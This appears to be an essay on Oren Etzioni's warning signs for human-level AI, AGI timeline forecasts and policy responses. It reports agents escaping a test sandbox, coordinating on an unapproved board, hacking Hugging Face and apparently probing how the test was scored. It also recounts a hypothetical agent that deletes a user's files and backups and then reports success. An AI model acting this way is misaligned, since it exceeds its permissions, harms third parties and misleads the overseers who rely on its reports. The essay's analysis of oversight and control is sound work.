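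A story he told on the podcast shows how a tool can do harm. In the 1990s he worked on software agents, under the motto "You tell the agent what, and it figures out how." He gave up the work because people had no good language for telling an agent what they wanted. In his example, the owner of a nearly full disk asks an agent to free up 20% of the space. The agent deletes the owner's important proposals and data sets, then the backups because they take up a lot of room, and reports success.

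The story illustrates Russell's argument about incomplete objectives on the scale of one computer. The agent does the damage even though it has no purposes of its own. Etzioni thought the problem had become much easier because people and agents can now talk in ordinary English or Hebrew. That will help whenever the agent stops to ask, but not when it is wrongly confident that it has understood.

He also doubted that AI would replace programmers. Even a junior programmer was "a lot more sophisticated than any coding bot", he told Aleph, because people's requests are vague. Someone who asks for a website hasn't said whether it is for professionals or consumers, or whether it has to load quickly on a phone. A programmer has to find out, and then write code that does what the client meant. His first canary tests a similar skill, turning a loose goal into a well-defined problem. He quoted a favorite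 saying, "Never mistake a clear view for a short distance", and thought the effect on jobs was "perhaps overstated".

Less than two years later, Etzioni (2026), in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, agreed with Gates that AI was displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base that pays for the safety net. This is a clear change from "overstated", but it doesn't quite contradict what he had said about junior programmers. A company can hire fewer beginners because its senior staff get more done with AI, even if no program could do a beginner's whole job.

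Etzioni took the danger of deepfakes very seriously, and by then he had spent more than a year on it. Deepfakes are realistic images, video or audio that AI has made or altered. He heard about their risks at a small meeting with President Biden in 2023. He pictured a fake video, released 48 hours before an election, of a candidate being rushed to the hospital. Journalists would have no time to disprove it before people voted. He found that the public had no good way to check whether media was fake, so he founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that built a free detector.

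Etzioni started before a fake had swung an election, because afterward would have been too late. Kokotajlo and Russell had made the same argument for preparing early for human-level AI. The comparison isn't exact, since deepfakes already existed in 2023 and the date of the election was known. Still, Etzioni evidently accepts that people should start preparing for a harm before it happens if it would be quick and hard to undo.

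### Agents that left the sandbox

By early 2026 Etzioni had gone back to agents, as co-founder of the startup Vercept. Its agent looks at the user's screen, finds the buttons and carries out tasks. He told GeekWire that "we haven't achieved artificial reliability" and that an agent might save him an hour and a half on one request but produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

Etzioni disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had described the birth of a new digital species. Etzioni said agents were "power tools, but still tools". But he called Moltbook, a social network for bots that had attracted 1.6 million agents in a weekend, a "security nightmare". Its agents ran on people's own machines, could see private information, and read posts in which strangers could plant instructions.

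That summer AI agents caused a much more serious incident. An OpenAI test model escaped the sealed-off computing environment where the company was testing it and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been using an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

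Etzioni debated the incident with Max Tegmark in a video for the New York Post. The Seattle radio station KUOW had interviewed them together as optimists in 2017. Etzioni said then that people were "really afraid" and shouldn't be, and Tegmark wanted more attention to the upside. They agreed that AI weapons could be devastating.

Nine years later, in October 2026, Etzioni wrote about the debate in a column headlined *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark*. He wrote that they disagreed about whether the breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error. Etzioni presumably blamed human error, since he sees AI as a tool. They agreed that companies can't be left to regulate themselves and that an AI system should have only the access it needs.

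Both descriptions of the breakout can be true. People were at fault because they gave the agents a task and built a sandbox the agents could escape. But nobody told the agents to attack another company, and the calculator in Etzioni's 2014 comparison would not have escaped from the same sandbox.

In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that a model will pursue its assigned goal by any available means unless its developers have trained it not to. On this account, Etzioni is right that the agents had no ultimate purposes of their own, but wrong if he thinks this makes them safe, because they took unauthorized actions to pursue a goal people had given them.

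The two points of agreement may matter more in practice. Restricting access is standard advice for any software, so Etzioni can recommend it without conceding that AI is more than a tool. His view on self-regulation fits Cappos's explanation that competition gives a company little reason to impose safety controls on its own. Some people inside the companies were asking for outside help too. That July, Democracy Now! introduced an interview with Tegmark by reporting on an open letter whose signers included senior employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signers said society might need "the option to buy time".

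The four canaries couldn't have settled Etzioni's argument with Tegmark, because they are signs of what AI can do and the argument was about whether it does what people want. A system could hold a good conversation and drive through a blizzard without showing whether it would stay in its sandbox.

Two weeks after that column, Etzioni wrote about elections again in *$137M spent on AI-generated midterm ads* (Etzioni, 2026). He reported that the AI political ads he had predicted were now on the air, and that American campaigns had made them, not the foreign operatives people might have expected. He proposed that an ad showing someone who hadn't agreed to appear should carry a plain label or not run.

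### His later remarks on each canary

Etzioni has said things since 2020 that bear on all four signs, though he didn't present them as verdicts on the list.

| Canary | What he said in 2020 | What he said later |
|---|---|---|
| Learning problems | "Machine learning" is a misnomer, because people do nearly all the work | A system "learns from data instead of following rules somebody wrote" (August 2026) |
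| Self-driving cars | Fully self-driving cars are further away than people thought | They are "looking a lot closer" after Waymo's success in San Francisco and elsewhere (September 2024) |
| AI doctors | Reading medical images is only a narrow slice of the job | AI could help with overworked doctors and their errors (September 2024) |
| Conversation | GPT-3 can't understand one sentence as richly as a ten-year-old | "In a very real sense, it does understand you" (September 2024) |

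Etzioni's largest reversal was on conversation. He called it "quite miraculous" that people could now talk to their programs, but warned that words like "understand" need care. Most people who said this would probably agree that AI can hold a substantive dialogue. But Etzioni didn't say that this warning sign had appeared, and he might want more from a dialogue than helpful answers.

Etzioni's statements about driving roughly matched the evidence. Waymo's cars had come closer to meeting the warning sign but had not met it. He had told Stanford HAI that if self-driving cars could reduce the 40,000 deaths a year on US roads, using them would be a moral imperative, and he was still talking about those deaths four years later. His comment on medicine was about helping doctors, so it has little bearing on whether AI could do their whole job.

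Etzioni (2026) gives the new description of machine learning in *An Opinionated Glossary of AI*. It seems at odds with his baby penguin comparison, but a glossary has to give a term its usual meaning, and he may still think the term is a bad one.

None of these remarks makes a canary harder to satisfy, so it would be unfair to accuse Etzioni of moving the goalposts. A better criticism is that he proposed the list to replace speculation with evidence but, as far as the public record shows, didn't assess which canaries had been met once there was evidence to judge them by.

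## Whether the signs left ample time to prepare

Etzioni promised "ample time" to design off switches and agree on red lines, counting from the moment a canary collapsed. The promise holds if:

lead time ≥ time to notice the sign + time to prepare

Lead time is the time between a sign's appearance and the arrival of human-level AI. Of Etzioni's four signs, the one about conversation had appeared by about March 2023. The one about learning problems is less clear-cut, but agents met most of its threshold during 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI valued its research agents' monthly usage at roughly twice its researchers' pay, not counting stock.

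The arrival date of human-level AI is harder to settle. Some prominent people say it has already arrived, and others expect it in the middle of the century.

### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

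Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dropped the hedging and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's campus there. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang's financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he offered no definition anyone could check, as Marcus complained within hours.

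On September 10 the AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on artificial general intelligence, compared Astra with the main tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It began by saying that none of them is generally accepted. One test requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and another requires AI to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain.

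Astra's benchmark results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had put it into a form that could be checked.

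Astra probably isn't human-level AI in the full sense. Such a system could do everything a researcher does, and OpenAI only hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was very confident that Astra could be caught failing at something trivial for an eight-year-old.

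Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models had already achieved AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, explains that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If generality alone is enough for AGI, it arrived at about the same time as the conversation sign, which would leave no lead time. But Etzioni was worried about what might follow AI as capable as people, and the chatbots of 2023 were not that capable.

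### Who expects what, and when

The AI Futures Project gives the earliest of the detailed forecasts. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues predicted two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down much:

- **Superhuman AI researcher.** A company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human ones working without AI. All the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027.
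- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** AI beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work. They gave this a 35% to 65% chance before 2028.

The group reached the 2027 date for the automated researcher in several ways. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. These results agree fairly well, but several draw on evidence from Anthropic, so they could easily all be wrong together.

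Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar with his "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In November 2026 he moved his estimate for minimal AGI before 2028 to a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His proposed test is stricter than the definition suggests, because teams with full access to the system would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

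Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

The much later dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of the panel that ran from April 20 to May 11. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree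 before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year this would happen if it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming that it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039. The headline date of 2050 therefore makes the experts sound a little more confident than they were. Combining the medians, which is only approximate because they come from different people, gives:

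chance by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

chance by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

The experts' figures don't reach an even chance until the late 2050s.

Different definitions of AGI only partly explain why people disagree by decades about when it will arrive. They account for some of the difference between Legg and the panel, because Legg's standard of matching a typical person is easier to meet than the panel's standard of beating a top professional in every office job. But Legg expects the step from minimal to full AGI to take three to six years, so on his view the easier definition makes the date only a few years earlier.

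The difference in definitions widens the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and the panel. The project's second milestone is harder than the panel's because AI must beat the very best experts, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The panel gave its easier milestone only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's milestone is harder in other ways, since a system must be on sale at a reasonable price and a majority of the panel must agree that it counts. Judging by the arguments over Astra, that agreement could take a while. These conditions might add several years, but they seem unlikely to add twenty.

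The two groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel also answered before Astra's release and before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project changed its mind.

Neither group's record justifies much confidence. The panel also forecast a METR measure of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, with length defined by how long the tasks take people. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure later revised to 75%. Then in November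 the group found that it had underestimated how much AI was speeding up research.

### How long after each sign

The table shows the time between each of the two signs and each estimated date of AGI's arrival. The dates of the signs are approximate, and the August 2026 column applies only if meeting most of the learning-problems threshold is enough.

| Whose estimate | Arrival date used | After conversation (March 2023) | After learning problems (August 2026) |
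|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang | September 2026 | 3.5 years | 1 month |
| AI Futures Project, AI better than top experts (35–65% chance) | End of 2027 | Nearly 5 years | 16 months |
| Legg, minimal AGI (65% chance) | End of 2027 | Nearly 5 years | 16 months |
| Hassabis | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 5.5 to 6.5 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Legg, full AGI | End of 2030 to end of 2033 | 8 to 11 years | 4 to 7 years |
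| Superforecasters, if it comes this century | 2047 | 24 years | 21 years |
| Experts, if it comes this century | 2050 | 27 years | 24 years |

Two of Etzioni's signs, self-driving cars and AI doctors, have not yet appeared, so they have no lead time to measure. If human-level AI arrives first, they will have provided no warning, but Etzioni's argument still holds if at least one other sign comes early enough.

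In *Response to Oren Etzioni*, Kokotajlo expected little time between either sign and human-level AI. He seems to have been too pessimistic about the conversation sign, which will have appeared almost five years before human-level AI even if the forecast from his own group, the AI Futures Project, is right. The sign about learning problems took about six years to appear, rather than the ten or more he had guessed. If his current forecast is right, human-level AI will follow that sign by little more than a year.

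### How long preparation takes

Etzioni did not estimate how long preparation would take. People who worried more than he did gave estimates ranging from many years to several decades. If it takes several decades, even the experts' date of 2050 leaves little time to spare, counting from March 2023.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect four years and four months later, in August 2025. If Europe had waited for the conversation sign and then worked at the same pace, those rules would have taken effect in July 2027, or in December 2030 if it had waited for machines that framed learning problems. Europe was ready sooner because it was already writing a law when ChatGPT came out. However, that law began as an attempt to deal with problems such as unfair hiring and credit scoring, which Etzioni had wanted governments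 to work on in the meantime.

The Act contains versions of both things Etzioni asked for. It bans some uses of AI outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it. But these red lines mostly concern what people do with AI, not how capable it may become. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, adds that models don't need approval in Europe before their release. In the United States, companies can voluntarily submit a model for government review before release, but the government says its review isn't a clearance.

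Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies are building layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and cut off their resources, because a large AI system runs on many computers and no single button can turn it off. OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Warning signs with promises attached

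The leading companies have improved on Etzioni's list by tying warning signs to promised actions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did this with the capability thresholds in their first safety frameworks, published in 2023 and 2024. For example, a company might promise that if a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, it would not release that model without certain protections against misuse and theft.

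Etzioni named signs but did not say who should act when one appeared, what they should do, or by when. A capability threshold specifies all three. The protections should also be ready by the time a model reaches the threshold, whereas under Etzioni's plan, people would only start designing them when a sign appeared.

The weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can change the framework. Anthropic is at or near its own threshold for faster AI research, a threshold similar to Etzioni's first canary. The companies' promises also mean little if nobody knows how to keep them. On September 6, the same day that Huang announced AGI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no company had solved alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

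Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar view. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, in a letter Faisal quotes, that no known method could ensure that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could make more capable systems safe.

Burnham responded the next day by asking other countries to agree on a red line. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states it as the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree on a Manchester Compact. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the compact would call for people to be able to intervene in what AI systems do,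 for companies to report incidents, and for independent safety checks.

The principle is simple, but it will be hard to tell when someone has broken it. For example, an engineer who approves code that no one has time to read is only formally in control. The timing is also awkward because G20 leaders usually meet late in the year. By then, if the AI Futures Project is right, a company will probably have an AI that can replace its best researchers.

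### Was the warning used?

Etzioni's defenders could point out that nearly four years have passed since AI became able to hold a substantive conversation, and that people used some of that time to prepare. Britain set up its institute in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4 came out. Companies wrote safety frameworks, Europe finished its law, and in 2025 California passed one requiring the largest developers to publish theirs and report serious incidents. This looks more like the gradual response that Grace described than the near-total lack of response that Yudkowsky complained of. If the panel's medians are right, two decades still remain.

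But people were reacting to ChatGPT and to fears about what would come next, and many had been worried for years. Hardly any of this happened because someone had agreed that a canary had fallen. Etzioni's argument leaves out the time it takes to notice a sign. That time has so far been long, and for anyone still waiting for an agreed signal, it hasn't ended. Meanwhile, the companies kept building more capable systems, and people who run their research and test their models say they don't know how to make the next ones safe.

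Nobody can know yet whether the time was ample, because that depends on which forecast is right. Someone who began preparing in March 2023 would have had plenty of time if the panel is right, but less than five years if the AI Futures Project is right. Waiting would have been reasonable only for someone who could rule out the earlier date, and the failed forecasts on both sides suggest that no one could.

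But the lead time isn't fixed, because the earliest forecasts assume nobody slows down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September. Pachocki, who had signed July's open letter asking the US government to pace AI development, expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. OpenAI has made one such decision, abandoning its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra by early October because of safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
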